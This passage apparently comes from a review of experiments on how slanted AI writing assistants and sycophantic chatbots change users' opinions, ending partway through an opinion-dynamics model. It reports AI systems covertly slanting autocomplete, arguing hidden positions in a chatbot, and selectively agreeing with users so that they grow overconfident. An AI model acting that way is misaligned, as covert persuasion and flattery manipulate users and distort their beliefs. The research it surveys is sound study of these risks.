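Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences in reply to a post on an imitation Reddit page about whether social media is good for society. They randomly assigned 507 people to write alone, 508 to write with an assistant that argued social media is good, and 491 to write with one that argued it is bad. Another 500 people then judged which side each of the 9,223 resulting sentences took.

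The assistants had a large effect on what people wrote. People who wrote alone argued in 28 percent of their sentences that social media is good and in 38 percent that it is bad. Those with the favourable assistant were 2.04 times as likely to argue that it is good (95% confidence interval 1.83 to 2.30), and those with the critical assistant were 2.0 times as likely to argue that it is bad (1.79 to 2.24).

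Haste explains some of this. The assistants moved the posts of people who finished within 160 seconds by 0.38 on a scale from −1 (bad for society) to 1 (good for society), compared with 0.20 for people who took four to six minutes. But few participants let the software write for them. Participants wrote 63 percent of their sentences without accepting any suggested words, and about one person in four accepted no suggestions.

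Beliefs moved less than the text did. In the survey afterwards, 35 percent of the people who had written alone said social media is good for society, compared with 45 percent of those who had used the favourable assistant. Researchers often express such differences in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary:

d = (average of assisted writers − average of unassisted writers) / standard deviation

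The effect on beliefs (d) was 0.22 with the favourable assistant and 0.19 with the critical one. With about 500 people in each group, the margin of error is roughly ±0.12. A d of 0.22 means the average assisted writer was more favourable than about 59 percent of the unassisted ones, compared with 50 percent if the assistant had no effect. The effect on the text was about 0.5, so beliefs moved roughly two-fifths as far as the writing.

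Only 10 percent of the participants who shared the assistant's view and 30 percent of those who disagreed with it said its suggestions were unbalanced. At the end, the researchers also asked participants what they had thought before the study. Random assignment should have given the groups similar earlier views, but the assistants shifted these answers too, by 0.14 standard deviations. People had probably come to remember their old opinions as closer to the assistant's than they really were, which would keep them from noticing that they had changed their minds.

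### A test that included the death penalty

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) reports two follow-up experiments on 2,582 people. The autocomplete suggestion about the Eighth Amendment came from one of these experiments. Four of the six researchers had also worked on the social media experiment.

In the first of these experiments, described in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026), 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardized testing in schools. One group wrote alone. Another received suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had set up to favour testing. A third read a fixed list of the assistant's arguments, then wrote without autocomplete. In the survey afterwards, the researchers placed the question about testing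 among unrelated ones to make the purpose harder to guess.

Autocomplete moved writers' opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, compared with writing without help. This is equivalent to almost half of the writers moving a full step, for example from neutral to mild agreement. A fixed list of the same arguments had a weaker effect, so new information can't fully explain the shift.

Williams-Ceci and colleagues conclude that part of the influence comes from people working the biased viewpoints into their own writing. That is plausible, but autocomplete's extra effect over the list might come from closer reading. Autocomplete showed each argument separately, just when the writer had paused to think, while people could skim the list and forget it.

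About 30 percent of the people with autocomplete accepted none of the suggested words, and their opinions shifted as well. Since they chose whether to accept suggestions, they may have differed from the other writers from the start. In the social media experiment, though, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions. If the same was true here, the people who accepted nothing would have started out less favourable to testing than average, so a pre-existing difference would be a less likely explanation for their final views.

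The other experiment measured opinions both before and after. Williams-Ceci and colleagues asked 1,097 people for their views weeks in advance, instead of avoiding the question as Jakesch and colleagues had. Each person then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The suggestions came from GPT-4 and leaned liberal or conservative depending on the topic. With this design, the drift is

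drift = (after − before) for assisted writers − (after − before) for unassisted writers

In the experiment, assisted writers moved towards the assistant's side and unassisted writers did not. According to Scientific American, this held across the topics. To illustrate with invented numbers, if assisted writers' average support for the death penalty fell from 3.2 to 2.8 on a five-point scale while unassisted writers stayed at 3.2, the drift would be −0.4.

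Earlier answers let researchers follow each writer, but a single person's change is still hard to interpret. Someone who answers 4 in January and 3 in February may just have been unsure both times.

### Why the warnings failed

Some participants in the second experiment received a warning about the assistant's bias before they wrote. Others learned about it immediately afterwards, before the survey. Neither the warning nor the later disclosure reduced the shift. Sterling Williams-Ceci, the lead researcher, told Dolan that the team had expected the warning to work because similar measures have helped against misinformation.

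The experiment may have been too small to detect a modest benefit from a warning. If the researchers divided the 1,097 people evenly among four conditions, each condition had about 274 people, and the margin of error on the difference between two conditions would be about 0.17 standard deviations. That is nearly as large as the belief drift in the social media experiment. The researchers also had each person's earlier answers, which narrows the margin, but they could still have missed the effect of a warning that removed a quarter of the influence.

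Outside drafting, warnings cut AI's persuasive effect by about 46 percent in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026). In drafting, the notices that Röttger and colleagues tried also failed, possibly because people know how to resist someone else's argument, whereas an autocomplete suggestion looks like the rest of their own sentence. Williams-Ceci wonders whether warnings need to appear next to the biased suggestion, as a marked phrase would, but nobody appears to have tested whether this reduces belief drift.

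The writers kept their shifted opinions after learning that the assistant was biased, but this is weak evidence that they endorsed those opinions. They may have decided that the assistant had a point. But most participants denied that it had influenced them, and people who believe they weren't influenced have no reason to reconsider.

### Judging suggestions instead of forming a view

Interviews by Bhat and colleagues suggest how an assistant's sentence can influence even a writer who rejects it. The writer stops composing to read the suggestion, then decides whether she agrees with it enough to keep it. If she keeps it, she adapts it to her own voice, often by adding examples from her life. The researchers call this "reactive writing" because her thinking starts from the suggestion rather than from her own memories and ideas.

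One of the 19 people interviewed, a trained writer, said the suggestions were an interruption: "I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence." The writer began typing fast enough to stop suggestions from appearing.

Writers often kept a suggestion simply because they didn't disagree with it. One had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted several critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". Similarly, someone writing a letter about the death penalty might plan to describe the grief of victims' families, accept an accurate sentence about the cost of appeals, and then spend the next paragraph on cost. She would agree with every sentence in the letter, even though it was no longer the one she had planned to write.

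Two participants came to trust the assistant so much that they began pressing tab before reading the whole sentence. Others disliked its opinions and argued against them, but they still wrote about the subjects it had raised.

Bhat and colleagues also analysed logs from 1,291 writing sessions, 462 of them without AI. The logs came from the 2023 social media experiment, so they explain its results but don't independently confirm them. People with an assistant took about 31 percent of their text from it but finished only about 7.5 percent sooner, in roughly 249 seconds instead of 269. Suggestions were on their screens for about 110 seconds. Based on when unassisted writers paused, the researchers estimated that the same software would have shown those writers suggestions for only 72 seconds. Assisted writers therefore probably spent about 40 seconds or more reading and judging suggestions.

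Seeing at least one suggestion on a topic, such as loneliness, multiplied the odds that a person wrote about it by 3.97 (95% confidence interval 3.65 to 4.23). Counting only text that people wrote themselves, the odds rose by a factor of 1.65 (1.50 to 1.82). If a topic would otherwise appear in 20 percent of essays, it would then appear in about 50 percent overall, and in 29 percent counting only people's own words.

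These odds probably overstate the assistant's influence, because a language model bases its suggestions on what the writer has already written. Someone who has begun writing about loneliness will see more suggestions about loneliness, so the writer may be influencing the assistant. Comparing the randomly assigned groups avoids this problem. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness, and people with the favourable one wrote more about keeping in touch across the world.

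The writers Bhat and colleagues interviewed felt in control throughout. Bhat and colleagues point to research on self-persuasion, which finds that people are influenced more by arguments they develop themselves, especially if they feel they are choosing freely. If that applies here, a writer's feeling of control could increase the drift. The interviews can't confirm this, but they do show that feeling in control is a poor guide to actual influence.

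### Three explanations and their predictions

Williams-Ceci names three psychological explanations for why writing could change an opinion.

- Under cognitive dissonance, people feel uncomfortable when what they have written conflicts with what they believe. A supporter of executions who has written "The death penalty should be abolished" can ease the discomfort by becoming less supportive.
- Under self-perception, people who lack a firm view work out what they think from what they have done. An undecided writer looks at her abolitionist letter and concludes that she must oppose executions.
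- Under biased scanning, writing about one side brings that side's reasons to mind. When a survey then asks for the writer's opinion, she thinks of wrongful convictions sooner than of retribution.

Each explanation makes different predictions about the four strategies. Nobody has tested these predictions directly.

| Strategy | Dissonance | Self-perception | Biased scanning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirroring | No drift if the assistant has the writer's view right | Little drift for a writer with a firm view, but an undecided one may adopt the default stance | She thinks mainly of reasons for her own side |
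| Several continuations | Little drift, because she can pick a sentence she believes | An undecided writer may adopt whichever view she picks, even if she picks it carelessly | Little drift if she reads the rival entries |
| Abstaining | The assistant creates no conflict | She has only her own words to judge by | The assistant brings no side's reasons to mind |
| Flagging | Less drift if she can blame the assistant for the wording | Less drift if she stops treating the words as her own | Drift continues unless the flag gives her the other side's reasons |

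Biased scanning seems to fit the results best. Dissonance and self-perception both depend on what the writer has written, so they have trouble explaining why people who accepted no suggestions also shifted. They could explain it if those people repeated the assistant's ideas in their own words, as some writers seem to do, judging by the logs. But under both explanations, learning about the bias afterwards should also have reduced the shift, since it gave writers an excuse for what they had written. Biased scanning can explain why the warnings failed, because knowing that a suggestion is slanted doesn't bring the missing arguments to mind.

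Biased scanning can also explain why the fixed list had a weaker effect, if an argument comes to mind less easily after reading it once than after writing about it. But several of these processes could operate together, and Williams-Ceci says the experiments were not designed to tell them apart.

Jakesch and colleagues considered other explanations for their results. People may have deferred to the assistant as an authority, since only 15 percent of those who disagreed with it said it lacked knowledge or expertise, but participants' comments gave little sign that they felt obliged to go along with it. The researchers also doubted that the assistant's arguments had convinced people, because their posts leaned its way from the first sentence instead of shifting gradually. That early lean is weak evidence about beliefs, because the first sentence could already contain suggested words and nobody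 measured opinions while people were writing.

A further experiment could distinguish between the explanations by asking some assisted writers to list reasons for the other side just before the survey. If biased scanning causes the drift, this should shrink it. Another group could see suggestions but be unable to accept them. If their views shifted as much as the other writers' did, accepting text would not be necessary for the drift. The results would matter to designers because, if biased scanning is the cause, a flag that reads "This takes a side" would do little to reduce the drift, while one that adds "Others argue that some murders deserve death" might reduce it.

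### Evidence from a separate team

The autocomplete experiments described so far come from overlapping groups of researchers. *Writing with AI Can Reduce Gender Bias in Hiring Evaluations* (Liu, Lee and Bai, 2026) is a more independent test, although it concerns judgements about people, not political questions. In the study, 672 participants evaluated the résumés of two applicants for a financial analyst job, "Jennifer" and "John". Depending on the participant's group, the autocomplete tool suggested stereotypically male traits (such as confidence), stereotypically female traits (such as being supportive) or neutral traits for Jennifer. The suggestions for John were always neutral.

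The suggestions clearly changed how people described Jennifer, but their effect on judgements was uneven. When the tool suggested male traits, 98 people chose her as the more trusted leader, compared with 75 when it suggested female traits (p = 0.03), though the difference across all three groups was not quite significant (p = 0.07). Participants also rated her as less warm when the tool suggested male traits. They could see their own evaluations while giving these ratings, so the ratings may partly reflect the text they had just written.

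Decisions changed even less. The share of people who would hire Jennifer was 44 percent with male traits, 41 percent with neutral ones and 39 percent with female ones, and chance could explain those differences. Her average salary offer was $984 below John's in the neutral group and $356 below in the male-traits group. Only the $984 gap was statistically significant, but that doesn't show that the two gaps differ.

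Liu and colleagues also found no consistent link between how many suggestions people accepted and what they decided. This somewhat resembles the shift among people who accepted no suggestions, but it could also mean that the suggestions had little effect on decisions. The experiment supports the claim that suggestions can affect some judgements, but gives no reason to expect them to change every later decision.

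### Strong slants, short sessions and paid writers

Jakesch and colleagues gave their assistant a strong slant because they wanted to know what an opinionated assistant could do. Of the full sentences it suggested, 86 percent supported the intended side and 8 percent were balanced, leaving at most 6 percent for the other side and a net lean of at least 80 percentage points. When people had already begun a sentence, as with "The death penalty should", only 62 percent of the suggestions supported the intended side.

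Ordinary assistants are usually less one-sided, but they do lean. In the IssueBench essays, the models' net lean against the death penalty was about 50 points. If the drift in writers' beliefs is proportional to the assistant's lean, an assistant like that would move beliefs by about 0.2 × 50/80 ≈ 0.13 standard deviations. This assumption is untested, and a mild slant might change beliefs more than this because it is harder to notice, or less because writers see both sides. An experiment would need about 1,000 people in each group, twice as many as Jakesch and colleagues had, for an 80 percent chance of detecting a drift of that size.

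Participants in the social media experiment earned $1.50 for a task that took about six minutes. They hadn't chosen the subject, and no one would hold them to what they wrote. A person who cares enough about the death penalty to write to a newspaper may have a firmer view and read suggestions more critically. The researchers also chose social media partly because few people have entrenched opinions about it. The second Williams-Ceci experiment better addresses this concern because its topics included the death penalty, but its participants also wrote on assigned topics.

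Some people may have adjusted their answers to please the researchers, but this is unlikely to explain most of the shift, because only about 14 percent of participants in the social media experiment guessed that it might be about the assistant's effect on opinions.

The models tested, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, are also far behind current ones, which may make better arguments and fit them more closely to a writer's text. A regular user would see biased suggestions in every email and document rather than in a single essay. Repeated exposure could shift users' views further, or they could learn to ignore the suggestions.

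### A covert chatbot over eight weeks

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a hidden slant over a longer period, but in a chatbot instead of a drafting assistant. They built a chatbot and had 3,160 registered voters from three US states use it for four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, some people used a version that argued against their view on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject could come up naturally. The others used an ordinary version, and at the end some of them had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

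The hidden arguments moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by only about 1 percentage point (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7), while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points (16.9 to 24.9). The table compares these results with those for autocomplete.

| Experiment | What people did | Shift towards the AI's side |
|---|---|---|
| Jakesch and colleagues | Wrote one post with slanted autocomplete | 0.22 or 0.19 standard deviations |
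| Williams-Ceci and colleagues, first experiment | Wrote one essay with slanted autocomplete | Nearly 0.5 points on a five-point scale |
| Velez and colleagues, hidden arguments | Used a slanted chatbot for eight weeks | 0.034 standard deviations, or 0.05 points on a five-point scale |
| Velez and colleagues, open persuasion | Had one conversation about basic income | 0.36 standard deviations, or 0.49 points on a five-point scale |

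On a five-point scale, slanted autocomplete moved opinions about as far as the open conversation did, and much further than eight weeks of hidden arguments. The comparison is rough because the topics, questions and participants all differed.

The hidden arguments were weak partly because people seldom met them. The chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of its users never encountered the subject at all. That was after the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. Assignment to the slanted version raised the share of people who heard its case at least once by 51 percentage points. Dividing the overall effect by this share estimates the effect on the people it reached:

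0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

This is still only about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation, so rarity can't be the whole explanation. The arguments were also brief, as the sentences about basic income came to 54 words in a typical conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

Drafting differs on both counts. A chatbot's hidden slant can appear only when its subject comes up, but a person who types "The death penalty should" has already raised the subject, and the assistant can then offer a slanted phrase at every pause. The writer also has to decide whether to put the words into a text under her own name, while a chatbot's user can read a remark about basic income and go back to planning a trip. The results therefore don't show that slanted autocomplete is harmless, though they do show that experiments which guarantee exposure can greatly overstate what happens in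 daily life, where most people seldom write about contested questions.

People were also somewhat more likely to notice the slant in the chatbot. Those who used the slanted version rated it slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it. A company that slanted its chatbot might therefore lose customers, but that risk is smaller for autocomplete if most writers consider one-sided suggestions balanced.

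A smaller test within the same project more closely resembles drafting. Before the eight weeks began, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which either quietly presented it in a positive light or gave a balanced account. The positive version moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.095 to 0.240), close to the 0.22 that Jakesch and colleagues found for autocomplete on the same subject. Three weeks later the difference was still 0.101 standard deviations, give or take about 0.08. A single conversation with a quietly slanted AI can therefore affect opinions for weeks, but none of the autocomplete experiments included a follow-up survey after a similar gap.

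## Whether an assistant that agrees makes views more extreme

The autocomplete experiments gave writers an assistant with its own slant. An assistant that mirrors the writer's views has no slant to pull her towards, which is partly why its defenders like it. But it may strengthen her existing view if it keeps supplying reasons for it. For example, someone who opposes executions except for war criminals might drop the exception after a month of help with abolitionist letters.

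Most research on this question has studied sycophancy, or unwarranted agreement. A mirroring assistant isn't necessarily sycophantic, but the experiments are relevant because both kinds of assistant give people reasons chosen to fit what they said.

### Evidence chosen to fit a belief

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows how agreement could mislead even someone who follows Bayes' rule perfectly and has no wish to be proved right. She tells a chatbot her hypothesis and receives a piece of evidence. A sycophantic chatbot draws that evidence from the world as it would be if her hypothesis were true, whereas an impartial one would draw it from the world as it is. She doesn't know the chatbot is sycophantic, so she treats the evidence as independent.

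Suppose that executions do not deter murder, but 40 percent of studies find that they do. If executions did deter murder, 60 percent of studies would find that effect. A thousand writers each think there is a 60 percent chance that executions deter murder. Batista and Griffiths assume that the probability of someone stating a hypothesis equals their confidence in it, so 600 of the writers tell the chatbot that executions deter murder and 400 tell it that they don't.

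The sycophantic chatbot shows a supportive study to 60 percent of the 600 and to 40 percent of the 400, which makes 520 writers in all. Their belief in deterrence rises to

(0.6 × 0.6) / (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4) ≈ 69 percent

The other 480 writers see an opposing study and fall to 50 percent. The average across the 1,000 is still 60 percent, so the group has learned nothing. An impartial chatbot would have shown a supportive study to only 400 writers, and the average would have fallen to about 58 percent, which is closer to the truth.

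Individual writers can become confident in a false claim even when the average belief doesn't change. A writer who keeps saying that executions deter murder will see about 30 supportive studies among the next 50. Each supportive study multiplies her odds by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each of the 20 opposing studies divides them by 1.5. Her odds rise from 1.5 to about 86, which makes her 99 percent sure of something false. With an impartial chatbot, she would have seen about 20 supportive studies and 30 opposing ones, and her confidence would have fallen below 3 percent.

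She is wrong to treat the supportive studies as evidence. This chatbot shows her a supportive study 60 percent of the time whether or not executions deter murder, so seeing one should not change her mind.

The chatbot in this example may have to invent studies. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) also simulates one that reports only true facts but chooses which to mention. Suppose it finds two real studies each time and shows her one that supports deterrence if it can. Only 40 percent of studies support deterrence, but at least one of the two will do so 1 − 0.6² = 64 percent of the time, so she will still drift toward the wrong conclusion. In the simulations, the truthful chatbot made fewer users 99 percent sure of something false, but it still misled some.

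Users are misled less when they know that the chatbot selects which studies to show. A writer who knew its exact rule would multiply her odds by only 1.3 for a supportive study. She would give an opposing study more weight than usual, because the chatbot would have shown it only if it had found nothing more supportive. In the long run she would learn the truth. Chandra and colleagues simulated users who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic but had to work out how much. These users went wrong less often than unsuspecting ones, but they were still vulnerable.

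The simulated users all started at 50 percent confidence, and the chatbot's only goal was to validate what they had just said. Some became confident of the truth and others of the opposite. In the same way, an assistant that mirrors an undecided writer's first tentative sentence could leave the writer convinced of something they happened to write by chance.

### A guessing game with numbers

Batista and Griffiths tested their argument on 557 people with a game in which players try to discover the rule behind three numbers. Everyone first saw 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers must be even, but a player might well guess "numbers that increase by 2". In each of three rounds, players stated a hypothesis and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right. Between rounds, GPT-5.1 showed them another sequence that fitted the true rule.

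The researchers varied how the chatbot chose its sequences. For a player who guessed "increase by 2", a confirming chatbot might show 8-10-12, which fits the guess, and a disconfirming one might show 2-8-14, which doesn't.

| Sequences the chatbot showed | Players who found the rule | Change in confidence, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| Chosen to contradict the player's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
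| Chosen to fit the player's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| Whatever GPT-5.1 chose without special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

Players with the ordinary chatbot did about as badly as those with the chatbot told to confirm their guesses, and random sequences led to five times as many discoveries. Comparing the confirming and disconfirming chatbots supports the theory less strongly, because chance could explain the difference in discoveries (p = 0.14).

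The effect on confidence is much clearer, but agreement raised confidence only a little. Most of the gap in confidence came from players who became less sure when a sequence contradicted their guess, so agreement mainly spared people a reason to doubt themselves. The size of the gap is somewhat uncertain because 16 percent of players who saw random sequences never gave a final rating, compared with 2 percent of those with the confirming chatbot.

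The game has a right answer, and so does the question of deterrence. Whether the state should ever kill a murderer is a question of values with no proven answer, so an assistant can't lead someone away from one. It could still make them more certain than their reasons justify.

### Political conversations with a chatbot that agrees

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on political opinions with 3,285 people. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the designs. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans rated their support for gun control and their certainty about it before and after a short discussion with GPT-4o. The researchers told the chatbot to validate the person's view, told it to question that view, or gave it no special instructions.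 A control group talked to it about owning cats and dogs. The second experiment used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

Iyer (2025) reports in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* that the validating chatbot made attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and 4.04 points more certain. The questioning chatbot made them 2.28 points less extreme than in the control group. These changes are small, roughly the difference between 75 and 78 on a 100-point scale of support, but they followed a single short conversation. GPT-4o without special instructions did not significantly increase extremity, which surprised the researchers.

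Without the control group, the study would have shown a gap of about 5 points between the validating and questioning chatbots, but not that nearly half of it was due to the questioning one. Other evidence on sycophancy has the same problem. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that people who discussed a personal conflict with an agreeing AI became more convinced that they were in the right. But the study compared them with people who used an AI designed not to agree, so it can't show how convinced they would have been without AI.

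The third experiment by Rathje and colleagues has the clearest implications for drafting. GPT-5, Claude and Gemini either agreed or disagreed with 1,183 people, with or without offering facts. When the chatbots gave facts, people ended up more extreme after agreement than after disagreement. When they gave none, the difference disappeared. Validation made the conversations enjoyable, but one-sided facts accounted for most of the change in attitudes. Removing the flattery from an assistant would therefore do little to keep views from becoming more extreme if it still supplied facts for one side, as a persuasive letter normally does.

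### Agreeing, neutral and challenging assistants

Later experiments have found little difference between an agreeing assistant and a neutral or ordinary one. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. Most discussed personal matters every other day with an AI that agreed, stayed neutral or challenged them, and the rest used no AI. People with the agreeing AI felt more certain of their perspective than those with the challenging one, but no more certain than those with the neutral one. Their certainty also stayed flat or declined slightly over the three weeks, although it should have risen if each conversation had built on the last. However, participants chose from 16 topics, such as careers and relationships, so the AI may not have agreed with the same opinion each time.

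In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) used questions closer to politics, such as whether governments should ban single-use plastics. They had 200 people discuss three of these questions with GPT-5.4-mini, either unmodified or told to be objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic. People changed their opinions about equally often with every version. They moved further from neutral in 19 percent of discussions with the objective version and in 26 to 28 percent with the others, but Naveed and Fain report these figures only descriptively. Confidence fell in 13.9 percent of discussions with the objective version, compared with 3.6 percent with the unmodified model.

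With only about 50 people per version, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect on opinions. In separate tests, the unmodified model already agreed with users' stated views 72 to 80 percent of the time, which may be why instructing it to be sycophantic added so little. Still, as in the number game, people became less confident mainly when the AI gave them reason to doubt.

### Which assistant people prefer and which they think is fair

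People in the experiments by Rathje and colleagues preferred the chatbots that agreed with them. They considered those chatbots unbiased and the disagreeing ones highly biased, although both argued for one side. Writers in the social media experiment were similarly poor at spotting a slant they shared. A developer that asks users whether its assistant is biased may therefore learn only that they like it to agree with them.

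When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three kinds of AI without labels, 54.6 percent chose to continue with the one that agreed. They tended to say it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to. Those who chose the challenging AI were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice. In the discussions that Naveed and Fain arranged, people rated the objective version 3.66 out of 5 for respect and the strongly sycophantic one 4.47, even though the objective version was instructed to be respectful.

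People seem to want only so much agreement. Neither of Naveed and Fain's sycophantic versions scored significantly higher than the unmodified model on respect, satisfaction or trust. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found that people considered an unusually sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than an ordinary one. The two researchers also tested 102 other models. Every one gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, but this tendency had not grown since 2024. Companies may already be building models that agree about as much as people want.

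### Advice that brought people closer together

The main experiment by Conlon and Schwardmann is the best evidence against the fear that agreement pushes people to extremes. About 1,500 Americans each made ten decisions, drawn from 30 kinds, such as how much money to give a stranger or how strongly to support a policy that raises incomes but causes inflation. They said which way they leaned, then either decided immediately or talked to a chatbot for about three minutes before deciding.

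About 62 percent of the points the ordinary chatbot made supported the side the person already leaned towards. Yet people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than they did without a chat. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82 percent had predicted that the chatbot would drive these people further apart.

Another version, told to help people feel confident about their leaning, raised the share of supportive points to 77 percent. Convergence fell to 0.03 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero. Sycophancy therefore pushed people apart, but the information in an ordinary conversation more than offset this effect. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect some slant and discount it. Consistent with this, people who used AI at least weekly converged more than those who used it less often.

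This result is less reassuring for drafting, because a persuasive letter may contain no points for the other side. Across the tasks, each extra percentage point of supportive arguments reduced convergence by about 0.011 standard deviations. If the pattern continued to 100 percent, a completely one-sided chatbot would push people about 0.2 standard deviations apart. That is a long extrapolation from conversations that were mostly about economic choices, but it shows why moderate sycophancy and a one-sided letter could have opposite effects.

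*Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* also found no sign that agreement makes views more extreme. Its 1,983 participants each picked a political issue that mattered to them and discussed it with a chatbot that either took their side or opposed it. Afterwards, the study found no difference between the two groups in how extreme their positions were. Everyone talked to a chatbot, so the experiment doesn't compare agreement with no conversation, and people may be especially hard to move on an issue they chose themselves. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, people who had talked to a chatbot that reinforced their views later expressed more agreement with the next human they talked to, which would be surprising if their views had hardened.

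### When the AI argues back

Arguing for one's own view with an AI can soften that view if the AI takes the other side. In *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation* (Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues, 2026), 527 Americans argued about questions such as voting by mail, some for their own view and others against it. Most argued with GPT-5.1, while 58 wrote an essay alone. Among people arguing for their own view, those who argued with the AI moved further towards the other side than those who wrote alone (d = 0.43, p = 0.017).

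The AI played an outspoken acquaintance at a party, opened with a provocative statement of the view participants opposed, and challenged them to answer it. They exchanged arguments on up to three parts of the issue, and the typical conversation lasted 16 minutes. A person who favoured voting by mail spent that time reading objections to it. A mirroring assistant would instead have written her defence of mail voting and left the objections out.

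When people were told to argue against their own view and faced an AI that defended what they really believed, their opinions moved no further than those of people who wrote the same kind of essay alone. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a knowledgeable chatbot's support for people's real opinions discouraged them from reconsidering. This is the closest the experiment comes to testing agreement, and it is tentative evidence that a fluent case for someone's own view can offset the effect of thinking through the other side.

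The evidence for both comparisons is weak. The 58 people who wrote without AI were split between the two kinds of essay, and 17 percent of those told to argue against their own view with the AI did not do so. The people without AI also had no partner, so a human opponent might have softened views as much as the AI did.

### From conversation to drafting

None of these experiments had an AI write a political argument for someone to present as their own. Naveed and Fain ran a separate writing study in which 198 people received feedback on complaint emails, but they barred the AI from writing the emails and did not measure beliefs.

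The finding about one-sided facts probably applies best to drafting assistants. A writer who asks for a letter in favour of the death penalty, and gets one citing four studies that are new to her, is in much the same position as Batista and Griffiths' reasoner. She has the advantage of knowing that she asked for one side, but that protection may fade. Zhu and colleagues discuss the sleeper effect, in which people forget their reason for discounting a message sooner than they forget the message itself. A month later, the writer may remember the four studies but not why she saw only those.

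The effects of praise and personal validation apply less well to drafting, since a letter to a newspaper doesn't include assurances to its writer that she is right. The convergence that Conlon and Schwardmann found is also a poor guide to drafting, because it was larger when the chatbot raised more points against the person's leaning.

An assistant could make the writer's view more or less extreme than writing alone would. Without one, she would probably have written a one-sided letter anyway, and thinking up her own reasons might have hardened her view. The assistant adds to this effect only if its arguments affect her more than her own would have. It could even reduce the effect by leaving her fewer reasons to think up herself. But Röttger and colleagues found that AI help makes writers look more extreme to readers, and a writer who rereads a forceful letter under her own name might decide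 that she feels as strongly as it sounds.

A direct test would measure people's views on the death penalty several weeks in advance, then ask supporters and opponents to produce a letter for their own side. Researchers would randomly assign them to one of four groups:

- One group writes without help, which shows how much arguing for a view hardens it anyway.
- Another asks an assistant for the letter and edits the result, as users of a mirroring assistant would.
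- A third does the same but sees the best opposing argument beside the draft. If its members harden less, the missing arguments are probably part of the cause.
- The last group only reads a letter that the assistant wrote for someone with the same view, which separates the effect of reading from that of writing.

Since hardening on the two sides would cancel out in an ordinary average, the researchers should calculate

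outward change = s × (view after − view before)

where higher numbers mean more support for the death penalty, and s is 1 for supporters and −1 for opponents. Mirroring hardens views if the outward change is larger in the group with the assistant than in the group that wrote alone. Certainty needs a separate question, since a person can become surer of a position without moving from it. The effect may be small, and an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between two groups would require nearly 1,600 people in each.

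## Whether small tilts add up across many writers

A shift of 0.1 standard deviations is too small to notice in one writer, but it could matter if millions of people share an assistant. If opinions on the death penalty followed a bell curve with half the public on each side, a shift of that size would move about 4 percent of people to the other side. Letters tilted by the assistant can also affect readers who never use it, and those readers may pass the effect on when they write.

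Tsirtsis and colleagues built a mathematical model of this process to accompany their editing experiment.

### How the model works

The model extends one that Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published in 1990. Each person in a social network holds an opinion between 0 and 1. In the example that follows, 0 means keeping the death penalty and 1 means abolishing it.

People update their opinions in rounds. A person's new opinion is a weighted average of the opinion she started with and the opinions her neighbours in the network appear to hold:

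new opinion = λ × initial opinion + (1 − λ) × average opinion her neighbours appear to hold

The weight λ is her stubbornness. Her neighbours only "appear" to hold these opinions because an AI has rewritten their messages. In the simplest version, the AI moves every message part of the way towards a fixed point, ν:

apparent opinion = m × real opinion + (1 − m) × ν

Here m is the share of the original opinion that survives. Tsirtsis and colleagues call ν the AI's neutral point, but it is neutral only in the sense that the AI leaves a message already at ν unchanged. With m at 0.8 and ν at 0.7, a writer at 0.2 appears to be at 0.30, and one at 0.9 appears to be at 0.86.

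If λ is 0.3, a person's new opinion is 30 percent her initial opinion, 56 percent her neighbours' real opinions (0.7 × 0.8) and 14 percent ν (0.7 × 0.2). Tsirtsis and colleagues compare the AI to an "invisible neighbor" that influences everyone and never changes its opinion.

### From a one-off bias to a lasting shift

The one-off bias, B, is how far the AI moves the average message before anyone has reacted to it. If x̄₀ is the average initial opinion, then

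B = (1 − m)(ν − x̄₀)

With an average of 0.45, B is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05.

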